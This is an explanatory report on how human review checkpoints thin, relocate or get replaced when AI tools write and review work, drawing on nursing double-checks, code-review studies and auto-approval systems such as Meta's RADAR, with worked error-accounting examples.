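# How review and oversight change when AI tools enter the work being checked

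## What does a review checkpoint do, and how can it change without being abolished?

A review checkpoint is a point in a process where someone must examine a piece of work, and can stop or change it, before it takes effect. For example, a second programmer approves a colleague's code, a doctor signs a clinical note, an auditor tests a company's transactions, or a moderator decides whether to allow a post. For most of the history of these checkpoints, one person did the work and another checked it. AI tools now do much of the work and a growing part of the checking. A checkpoint can lose most of its effect while the rule that created it remains in force, which makes it hard to see how these checkpoints have changed.

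Hospitals had this problem long before AI. Before a nurse gives a child certain drugs, many hospitals require a second nurse to verify the patient, the drug and the dose. Ideally the second nurse works through the details alone, then compares results with the first. In practice the first nurse often reads out the drug and the dose, and the second looks at the syringe and agrees. Researchers call this a "primed" check, and it leaves the same two signatures on the chart as an independent one. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in England. Nurses there met the two-signature rule with primed checks, which the researchers regarded as performative at best.

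### What review is for

The obvious purpose of a review checkpoint is to catch errors, though the evidence that it does so can be thin even where the practice is nearly universal. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier research survey that found three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer medication errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses complied.

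Review also spreads knowledge. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists benefits of code review besides finding defects, including knowledge transfer, team awareness, shared ownership of the code and a record of the reasons behind each decision. A reviewer who reads a colleague's work learns how that part of the system behaves and can repair it when the colleague is away.

A review checkpoint also assigns responsibility. Engineers quoted in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability among colleagues as something like a social contract. When a language model gave the feedback, they felt answerable only to their own professional standards.

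Review also acts as a deterrent before any reviewer opens the file. *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) reports that one team's code was clearly better after four months of mandatory review, partly because review reminded programmers that other people would see what they wrote. This is the team's own account, with no comparison group, but the mechanism is familiar from fraud control. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's 2025 rulebook for federal managers, likewise says that controls can deter fraud by raising the odds of detection and prosecution. It also requires managers to document transactions and the checks on them, so that an outsider can later examine both. Leaving a record is the last of review's jobs, but a record can only show so much, as the two signatures on the ward prove only that two nurses signed.

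These jobs can be separated, and much of the disagreement about AI and review is about which of them a machine can take over. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents can serve every goal of software review at lower cost than colleagues can, including knowledge transfer, since an agent can explain any change on demand. The paper draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Monperrus concedes that informal conversation between colleagues may shrink, and keeps human approval for cases where a named person must bear legal accountability. Sceptics agree about accountability. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies and concluded that, with automation, tools that cannot bear responsibility may do part of the evaluation while the people around them remain formally accountable.

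### Four properties of a checkpoint

*Coverage* is the share of items that receive any review of a given kind. *Depth* is how closely the reviewer examines an item. People often confuse the two because coverage is easier to count than depth. In the observational studies that Zhao and colleagues describe, nurses performed the required double-check for between about half and nearly all doses. Those figures measure coverage, and many studies in the field count a documented second check as compliance without assessing how independent or attentive it was.

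A reviewer can be independent in an organizational or a statistical sense. Organizational independence means that the reviewer is not the person who did the work. *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for the storage of spent nuclear fuel, requires this of inspectors. Statistical independence is stricter and requires that one party's mistakes not make the other's more likely on the same item. If one nurse announces a dose before a second nurse checks it, the second is liable to repeat the first one's mistake, even though they are different people.

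The remaining property is the *power to stop the work*. The same nuclear rule provides for "hold points", beyond which work should not proceed without a designated representative's consent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of power as one of four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet. Someone lacks it if they can only observe, if their stop button does not work, or if the organization ignores their objections by default. The other three conditions are enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention, which dull, uneventful work can make impossible for a normal person.

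### Five ways a checkpoint changes

*Removal* is the simplest change. The organization repeals the requirement, and items go through without that review. This at least leaves a record, since somebody has to rewrite the rule.

*Thinning* means that the rule stays in place but reviewers pay less attention. It can happen without anyone deciding on it, when the volume of work grows but the number of reviewers does not, or when reviewers come to expect that the work is fine. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skipped double-checks or did them less thoroughly because of interruptions, workload, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low. A second checker can even make matters worse if each nurse relies on the other to be careful.

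*Relocation* moves the examination that matters upstream, into the instructions and automatic tests that shape the work before a reviewer sees it, or downstream, into monitoring after release. GAO says the main difference between preventive and detective controls is timing. Preventive controls act before an unwanted event, while detective controls find and correct it afterwards. Timing can make a large difference to the consequences. An agency can often recover a mistaken payment, but a nurse cannot take back an injection. GAO therefore has managers consider prevention first, and speed up detection where prevention is not feasible.

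*Substitution* puts a machine in the reviewer's place. An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines work and comments on it, with or without the power to approve it. Under auto-approval, a rule lets an item pass on the machine's judgment, with no human decision on that item. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is plausible for a data-validation rule, which applies the same test every time, but it does not extend to a language model, which makes something closer to a judgment and can get it wrong.

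*Strengthening* raises one or more of the four properties, sometimes while lowering another. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining an independent check precisely, requiring it only in higher-risk situations, and supplying the staff and workflow that make it feasible. That would reduce coverage to increase depth. The studies they reviewed reported better compliance after measures such as visual reminders, feedback and barcode-supported auditing, though the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

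Both thinning and relocation can happen without any change to the written policy. Policies usually specify an act that an outsider can verify, such as a second signature or an approval before release. They don't specify how much attention the reviewer must give, so attention can fall a long way without anyone breaking the rule. With relocation, the required step still takes place, but the decision is made elsewhere. For example, a team that relies on automatic tests to find faults, and on quick reversal when the tests fail, may keep approving every item as a formality. Political scientists call this drift. The rule stays the same while its circumstances change, as when inflation erodes a minimum wage that the legislature has never changed. GAO warns managers that existing controls may stop being effective when conditions change, and expects them to revise the controls before they make a significant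 change to a program.

### Counting what gets through

To compare a checkpoint before and after such a change, it helps to follow the errors. Sort the faulty items by the route they take through review, so that each belongs to one route only. Then:

errors caught = the sum, over all routes, of (errors on the route) × (chance that someone or something notices) × (chance that noticing changes the outcome)

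The rest are escaped errors, which pass every checkpoint and take effect. Coverage determines how many errors take each route, depth and independence affect the chance of noticing an error, and the power to stop affects the last factor.

In an invented example, a firm produces 1,000 items a month, of which 50 are faulty. People read every item and catch 60% of the faulty ones, so 30 are caught and 20 escape. (The example assumes for now that the firm corrects every fault a reviewer notices.) The firm then adopts AI tools and produces 3,000 items a month. The fault rate stays at 5%, so 150 are faulty. An AI reviewer reads everything and catches 50% of the faulty items. People now read only the items the firm considers riskier, a practice known as risk tiering. These include 60 of the faulty items, and the people, now more hurried, catch 40% of those.

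The AI alone checks 90 of the 150 faulty items and catches 45. People and the AI both check the other 60, and the AI catches 30 of them. If human and machine misses are independent, people catch 40% of the 30 that the AI misses, or 12, which brings the total to 87. If people catch only faults that the AI also catches, they add nothing and the total is 75.

| Invented example | Before | After, misses independent | After, people catch only what the AI catches |
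|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty items | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Caught | 30 | 87 | 75 |
| Share caught | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 63 | 75 |

In the independent case, the detection rate falls only from 60% to 58%, which gives a manager who tracks it little reason to worry, but the number of escaped errors more than triples, from 20 to 63. Which figure matters depends on where the harm falls. A firm that sells three times as many items may accept three times as many complaints. The count is probably the better guide when faults accumulate in one place, such as a large program that somebody has to keep running. However, the count treats all errors as equal. If the risk tiering is good, the 63 escaped errors may include fewer dangerous ones than the 20 did.

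If the AI reviewer can only comment, and authors dismiss a fifth of its correct warnings on items that no person reads, the number of faults caught on that route falls from 45 to 36. Deterrence matters too, because it affects how many faults enter the work. If authors grew careless because no colleague would read their work, and the fault rate rose from 5% to 6%, another 30 faulty items would arrive each month.

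The gap between 87 and 75 comes entirely from overlap between the faults that the AI and the reviewers miss. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the mathematics for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. When the two examine the image separately, the chance that both miss a feature is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both. In the invented example, the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With full overlap the chance of a double miss is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.20. The covariance can also be negative. If people caught only faults that the AI misses, the chance of a double miss would fall to 0.10 and the firm would catch 99 of its 150 faults, without any reviewer becoming more accurate.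 For this reason, Strigini and colleagues took seriously the idea that a designer might accept a weaker machine if it failed on different cases from its users. They also doubted that readers perform the same with the machine as without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or stop looking, is one reason to share that doubt.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates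 Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Better models may not solve this, since according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors. All three works compare AI models only with each other, so none measures how a person's errors covary with an AI's when both review the same work.

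### What a clean sample proves

The accounting requires the number of faulty items, which an organization rarely knows. But it can closely examine a random sample of finished work. If a fraction p of all items is faulty, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)^n. When p is 5% or more, a sample of 59 items will have no errors less than 5% of the time. Finding none in 59 items therefore rules out an error rate that high at 95% confidence.

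Setting the chance of a clean sample equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest fault rate that the sample leaves open, a method *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses for side effects in small medical trials. The answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30 items. Five hundred clean items thus rule out only rates above about 0.6%. If an organization released 100,000 items a month and 500 were faulty, a random sample of 500 would still be clean about 8% of the time. In the invented firm, where 63 of 3,000 items go out faulty, a random sample of 59 would be clean more than one time in four.

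All this assumes that the examiner sees every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search was behind any "zero events" result. If the examiner notices only 40% of faults, like the hurried reviewers in the example, then finding no errors in 59 items rules out only error rates above about 12%.

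## What happened to human code review when AI began writing most of the code?

Programmers who share a project rarely edit its main code directly. A developer copies the code to a separate branch, makes a change there and opens a pull request, which shows every line the change would add or delete. Automatic tests run on the branch. One or more colleagues then read the changed lines, and on the hosting site GitHub they can comment, ask for changes or approve. The author revises the code until the reviewers are satisfied, and someone with permission merges it into the main code. Many teams set GitHub to block a merge until someone other than the author has approved it. An approval without written comments is a silent approval.

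A pull request carries a review and its record. Treude and Baltes (2026) note in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that it also bundles changes for testing and merging, and lets outsiders without editing rights offer contributions.

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in plain language, edits files across a project, runs the tests and can open the pull request itself. One developer can run several agents at once. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Coding agents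 don't help colleagues read code faster, so work accumulates at review.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized software company through the change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a "2x" target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case for AI's effect on output because it was keen on AI, had no cap on tool budgets and had many new code repositories.

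The study relies on developers having started using the AI tools in different months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, and checked it against colleagues' output in the same months, including 113 who never started. If everyone had responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, raising all the counts by 10%, the colleagues' counts would have risen too, and the comparison would remove the increase. The method assumes that the developers who started would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption, but a developer who changed other habits in the same month would still distort the result.

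Output barely changed when the company announced its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers' main estimate for April 2026 is a 1.46-fold increase, and their estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

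The company's total volume rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people acting as reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. If output per developer also doubled, the number of active authors must have grown by about half, which is about as fast as the number of reviewers grew.

By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

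These review figures are before-and-after trends for the whole company and are not part of the staggered comparison, so a change in review policy or project mix could explain part of them.

Percentages of a fast-growing total are also easy to misread. The table converts them into counts, starting from an arbitrary 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests with… | Before | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
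| Any status (total) | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A silent human approval only | about 50 | about 150 | about 3 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| An AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 | about 14 times |

The two sets of baselines match only roughly. The 3.1 is relative to January to April 2025, while the starting shares come from a longer monthly series. Among merged pull requests, the commented share peaked at about 48% before the target. Starting from 48%, commented reviews would have risen only 1.4 times, rather than the 1.7 in the table. The ninefold figure is even more sensitive to its starting point, which is small. With 13 unreviewed changes at the start instead of 11, it would be under eightfold. The figures for reviewers give some support to the 1.7. If the typical reviewer commented on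 as many changes as before, and there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews should have risen about 1.5 times.

People at this company commented on more changes than before, so attentive review did not collapse. But nearly all the growth in changes came from ones that a colleague approved without comment or never opened, and an author's chance of getting a written comment from a colleague almost halved. That share probably matters more than the count for deterrence, while the count matters more for maintaining the program, where faults accumulate.

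He and colleagues tracked the time within which nine in ten of the company's merged pull requests were finished. It climbed to about 66 hours in 2025 and then came down. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company coped by sending fewer changes through this kind of review and, late in the period, by starting to let some through on an AI reviewer's approval alone.

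### How common are unreviewed merges elsewhere?

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses a broader set of company data, covering about two years of records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that companies need to watch their teams more closely.

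Faros AI's most quoted review figure is that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, human or AI. This is a relative rise, so it does not mean that 31% of merges went unreviewed. If 2% of merges had no review at the start, a 31.3% rise would bring the share to 2.6%, and if 20% had none, to about 26%. Faros AI gives no starting share, so readers can't tell whether the problem is minor or serious. It is also unclear whether the share of merges without review rose by 31.3% or the number did. Merges per developer went up by 16.2%, so if the figure refers to the number, the share would have risen by only about 13%.

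On the same relative scale, the share of changes without human review at the company with the 2x target rose by about 190%, from 11% to 32%. That is a much larger increase than Faros AI's, but the two aren't directly comparable because at least half of those changes had an AI review, and Faros AI would not have counted them as unreviewed.

Faros AI also found that the median time in review rose by 441.5%, which fits the queue that He and colleagues describe. However, this measure is elapsed time, so it includes time when a pull request sits untouched as well as time spent reading it. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in these records by themselves, so the figures mostly describe people who used AI assistants and submitted the work under their own names.

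### Did more errors get through?

The researchers looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, to check whether the unread changes contained more faults. If lenient review had let many more bad changes through, reverts should have become more common. Instead, their share of all pull requests fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise among a developer's own pull requests after that developer started using AI. The researchers claim only that this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

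Revert counts are an imperfect measure of the errors that escape review. For a revert to happen, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. A security hole that nobody has exploited prompts no revert, and neither does the same logic copied clumsily into five places. Undoing a change gets harder once other changes build on it, and a developer with an AI agent may find it quicker to request a fix. People who read code also find some of its faults, so with fewer readers, the same number of escaped errors could produce fewer reverts.

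A count can also grow while its share stays stable. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer were up 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Bug fixes per developer were up 2.6 times, more than any other type of change. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by about the same margin, so they may just have been busier.

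Faros AI reports much worse results, with incidents (failures in a running system) per pull request up by 242.7%. That is hard to reconcile with the same report's finding that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merges per developer by 16.2%. If both applied to the same teams, with the same number of developers, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. The figures probably come from different sets of teams, or a few extreme teams dominate an average. Faros AI also reported only metrics with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures that stayed flat would not appear. And since AI use mostly grew over time, comparing low-use with high-use quarters largely means comparing earlier quarters with later ones, when other things had changed too.

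The study is careful, but its measure of quality is weak, and the measure in the broad dataset is doubtful. An accounting of errors would require close examination of a random sample of merged changes, some with human review and some without, which neither source provides.

### Do people review agents' code differently?

At the company with the 2x target, the loss of human review was not concentrated in AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The comparison is only suggestive, because developers may have used AI for safer changes or for more awkward ones.

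Results from public projects at first seem starker. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people reviewed the two at nearly the same rate. Duma and colleagues narrowed the sample to these repositories and found that a person took part in reviewing 2,896 of 9,616 agent pull requests (30.1%) and 1,718 of 5,574 human ones (30.8%). The 61% figure has no human comparison, so it does not by itself show that people let agents' code through with less review.

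Subtracting the shared repositories from the full sample leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which 17,840 (74%) had no recorded review, compared with 29% in the shared repositories. The overall figure of 61% therefore depends heavily on which repositories agents work in. Some of the remaining repositories may have only one active developer, and so no colleague to review the code, whoever writes it.

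In the shared repositories, the kind of human involvement did differ between agent and human pull requests. People were the only reviewers on about 6% of all agent pull requests and 17% of human ones. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it by name to fix a formatting error, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' code and fewer than 2% of those on human code. Someone who sends an agent back to rerun the tests is paying attention to the work, but is acting more as the agent's manager than as an independent judge of the result. The remaining comments are not all deep criticism either, since Duma and colleagues grouped detailed technical remarks with "thanks" and "LGTM" (short for "looks good to me").

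They also had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review at all. At the company with the 2x target, the same rule would have put the share of changes without human review at 79% in April 2026, when the true figure was 32%, and at 61% before the surge, when the true figure was 11%. The match with the 61% for agents on GitHub is a coincidence, but it shows how alarming an ordinary review process can look when only comments count. The finding that agent and human code had similar review rates is more reliable, unless people silently approve one kind much more often than the other.

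Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over time and found that humans reviewed a growing share of agents' code. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, which was steady at about 14%. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work without human review at first and then reconsidered.

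Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones depends on how the developer who set the agent to work is counted. That developer was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only person to do so in 21.5% of human pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

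For most of the purposes of code review, it seems better to have a second person check the agent's code than to rely only on the developer who requested it. The developer did not write the code and may well spot a slip in it. But if the request rested on a misunderstanding, the agent will have built the wrong thing and it will look right to the developer. If the developer is the only reviewer, no one else learns how the code works or shares responsibility for it.

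*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. These results are compatible with the rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as the opposite trend. Approvals and comments by the same reviewers are closer to a measure of depth than of coverage, so people may now be reviewing more of the agents' changes but looking at each one more briefly. A later section on reviewer psychology discusses why familiarity would have that effect.

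### What AI reviewers added

AI reviewers comment on a narrower range of things than the colleagues they partly replace. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 public projects. More than 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed to a defect. People did that too, but they also asked what the code was for, requested tests and explained how the project did things. Those other comments spread knowledge, and the AI reviewers rarely made them.

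AI reviewers suggested 88,011 edits and people suggested 25,673. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of those from people, so they accepted a similar number from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Of the roughly 73,000 AI suggestions that developers did not adopt, more than half were either wrong or addressed a problem that the developer fixed another way.

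The largest study of whether review improved overall is *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), by Zhong, Noei and colleagues in the same research group. They traced 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects through three eras. In the first, no generative AI took part in review. In the second, language models commented on changes, and in the third, agents could also look up other files and run tools before commenting. Projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, or that waited for agents and then adopted them fast, reached decisions faster in the agent era than in the first era. Projects that had rushed to adopt the earlier language models did not. The researchers found no improvement in review quality in any group, and they found a decline in the projects that had rushed.

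The speed measure divides the number of days from opening a pull request to the decision on it by thousands of changed lines. A 100-line change that waits two days scores 20 days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that waits two days scores 2. A project could therefore appear ten times faster just by submitting bigger changes, and the researchers found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger ones. But they also counted pull requests that waited more than two days, without adjusting for size. These became less likely when an agent opened the review or several agents took part, in the same two groups of projects that appeared faster. So some of the gain in speed is probably real.

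The quality measure is weaker. It counts "review smells", which are warning signs such as an empty description or a very large change. More than 80% of pull requests already had at least one before any AI reviewer arrived. The increase came mainly from one smell, Review Buddies, which flags an author's work if the same reviewer, human or AI, covers at least half of that author's pull requests. The rule makes sense for people, since two friends who always approve each other's code may share bad habits, but a team that has one AI reviewer comment on everything will trigger it for every author from the first day. Among the early adopters, AI took part in more than 90% of reviews, and the rate of Review Buddies rose by 23 to 26 percentage points, while the other smells did not follow this pattern.

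We can therefore conclude almost nothing from the finding of "no better quality". The concern behind the rule is real, because one AI reviewer used everywhere will miss the same kinds of fault everywhere, but counting account names does not measure that. A team could clear the warning by rotating among three AI reviewers built on the same model and still miss nearly the same kinds of fault.

The study is more informative about how people behave once an AI reviewer has gone first. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that agents opened or shared among themselves, an agent inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. A count of human involvement would include that pull request as a joint review with a written human comment. The sample contains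 only pull requests that a person or tool reviewed, so it cannot show whether the number with no review went up.

In the public projects studied so far, AI reviewers mostly could not approve or block changes. In GitHub data from 2025, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found 281 pull requests that only AI had reviewed, and in all of them the AI only commented, without approving or requesting changes. Developers merged 45.2% of these, and 68.4% of comparable ones that only people had reviewed. The researchers attribute the difference to noisy AI comments. However, they measured noise only in the pull requests that developers closed without merging, so they could not show that the merged ones had better comments. Maintainers may simply not have wanted the changes that only a bot had commented on.

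### Reviews that leave no record

All of these studies rely on traces that people and machines leave on pull requests, but some teams have started to review code elsewhere. A developer can question an agent about its code in the same conversation that produced it, ask for changes, and open a pull request only when satisfied. The pull request may then need only a click. Treude and Baltes point out that a researcher who looks for comments would class such a change as unreviewed. So the Faros AI figure for unreviewed merges could keep rising even if someone examined every change.

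Some changes no longer have a pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool in which developers write, review and merge code inside conversations with agents. A colleague can open a side conversation, ask the agent to explain a change and attach comments to the code. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own repository, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. None of those changes can appear in a dataset of pull requests. Projects that disable pull requests to keep out outsiders' submissions also disappear from such datasets, which biases the samples if those projects differ from the ones that remain.

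Replacing pull requests still seems to be rare. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents from companies, maintainers and commentators, and only Zed reported using a replacement. But nobody has measured how much review already takes place in conversations that end in an ordinary pull request. In much of that review, the developer who requested the code may be checking it alone, which again raises the question of whether that person counts as a reviewer.

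A saved conversation could in principle be better evidence than a pull request, since it would show what a reviewer asked and what the agent changed in response, whereas an approval without comments shows only a name and a time. It is unknown whether saved conversations would help later reviewers find faults, because none of the documents that described lost records as a problem had tested this. Access will depend on where the conversations are stored. A company called Entire makes a tool that saves the prompts and the agent's actions in the code repository, so anyone who can read the repository can study them. Delta's conversations are stored on Zed's servers, so outside researchers would need the company's help to see them.

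## Can an AI reviewer be trusted to approve changes by itself?

In the public projects that researchers studied in 2025, AI reviewers could mostly only comment on changes. Several software makers have since let them approve changes. GitHub began letting its AI assistant, Copilot, do so in September 2026 (Smith, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, 2026). PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, now accepts an AI reviewer's approval of its own maintainers' pull requests (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026). Anthropic sells agents that can also approve pull requests (Razzaq, *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*, 2026).

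Whether auto-approval is safe depends on which changes the AI gets to approve, how many faults it misses in them, and how quickly someone can undo a mistake.

### From proposed change to release

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account. It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which reviews and merges some of the company's code without human approval. Meta's developers were each producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

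Such a system starts with exclusion rules, which send some changes to a person however harmless they look. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US rules on corporate financial reporting, and anything that already needs extra reviews. At the web-hosting company Vercel, people must review any pull request that changes 100 or more files or touches specially protected parts of the code, according to the company's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

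Most of the remaining changes get a risk score. Meta's score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. By default, a change written by a person must rank among the safest 5% to qualify, and one written by AI among the safest 20%. Meta relaxes this to 50% for trusted "runbooks", stored prompts for a particular job such as removing unused code. To be trusted, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day.

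Customer.io, which sells marketing software, scores risk differently. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the system first measures complexity from the number of lines, files and components involved. It then raises the score if the change touches a sensitive area such as encryption or permissions. It considers tests and rollback plans only after that. Good tests can make the system more confident about a complex change, but the change still counts as complex.

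At Meta, a language model then reads the code and sorts each part of the change as safe or risky. Formatting, documentation and extra logging count as safe, while apparent bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risky. If any part is risky, the whole change goes to a person. Otherwise, the model must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for the change to pass. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that score 8 or more turn out to be faulty. Purely mechanical edits skip the AI review if Meta has already vetted the program that makes them.

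If the automatic tests also pass, an AI-written change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. RADAR has two levels of approval for code that people write. Both let the author merge immediately, but the lower one requires a colleague to read the change afterwards. Meta then releases new code in stages, monitors it and rolls it back if something breaks. It can also pause automation for any type of change that has caused an incident.

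Vercel's simpler system uses a language model to label each pull request as high or low risk, and automatically approves those labelled low risk. The model judges how much harm a change could do, not whether the code is correct, so it would pass a clumsy change to a page's colours, which can't do much damage.

### What Meta's results can show

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes at Meta and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of all other changes at the company.

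Both rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. This could make RADAR look safer than it is, because a change that never goes live can't cause an incident. If none of those 203,570 went live, and the comparison group contained only changes that did, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be a little over half that of other changes, instead of one-third.

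Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's risk thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making it less safe. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the switch but none from before it. Their revert and incident rates combine all the changes RADAR reviewed under both thresholds, so an increase in incidents among the newly eligible changes might not be visible.

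Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes with human reviewers took more than four times as long to close.

The larger problem is that RADAR chose changes that looked safe and left the rest to people, so its changes would probably have had fewer incidents even if nobody had reviewed them. A good risk score alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have six times the average incident rate and the others 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 times the average, a 13.5-fold difference before any review.

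Suppose a company lets an AI reviewer approve its 600 routine changes and has people review its 400 difficult ones. The AI catches a quarter of the faults in the changes it reviews, and people catch three-quarters of the faults in theirs. Engineers later revert every faulty change that gets through.

| Invented example | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Later reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
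| Routine changes, AI reviews | 600 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Difficult changes, people review | 400 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Routine changes, if people had reviewed them | 600 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.3% |

The changes the AI reviews are reverted at one-third the rate of those people review, as at Meta. This doesn't make the AI the better reviewer, because it lets through three times as many faults as people would have on the same changes. The company might still prefer this arrangement, since it saves 600 human reviews and results in only four extra reverts.

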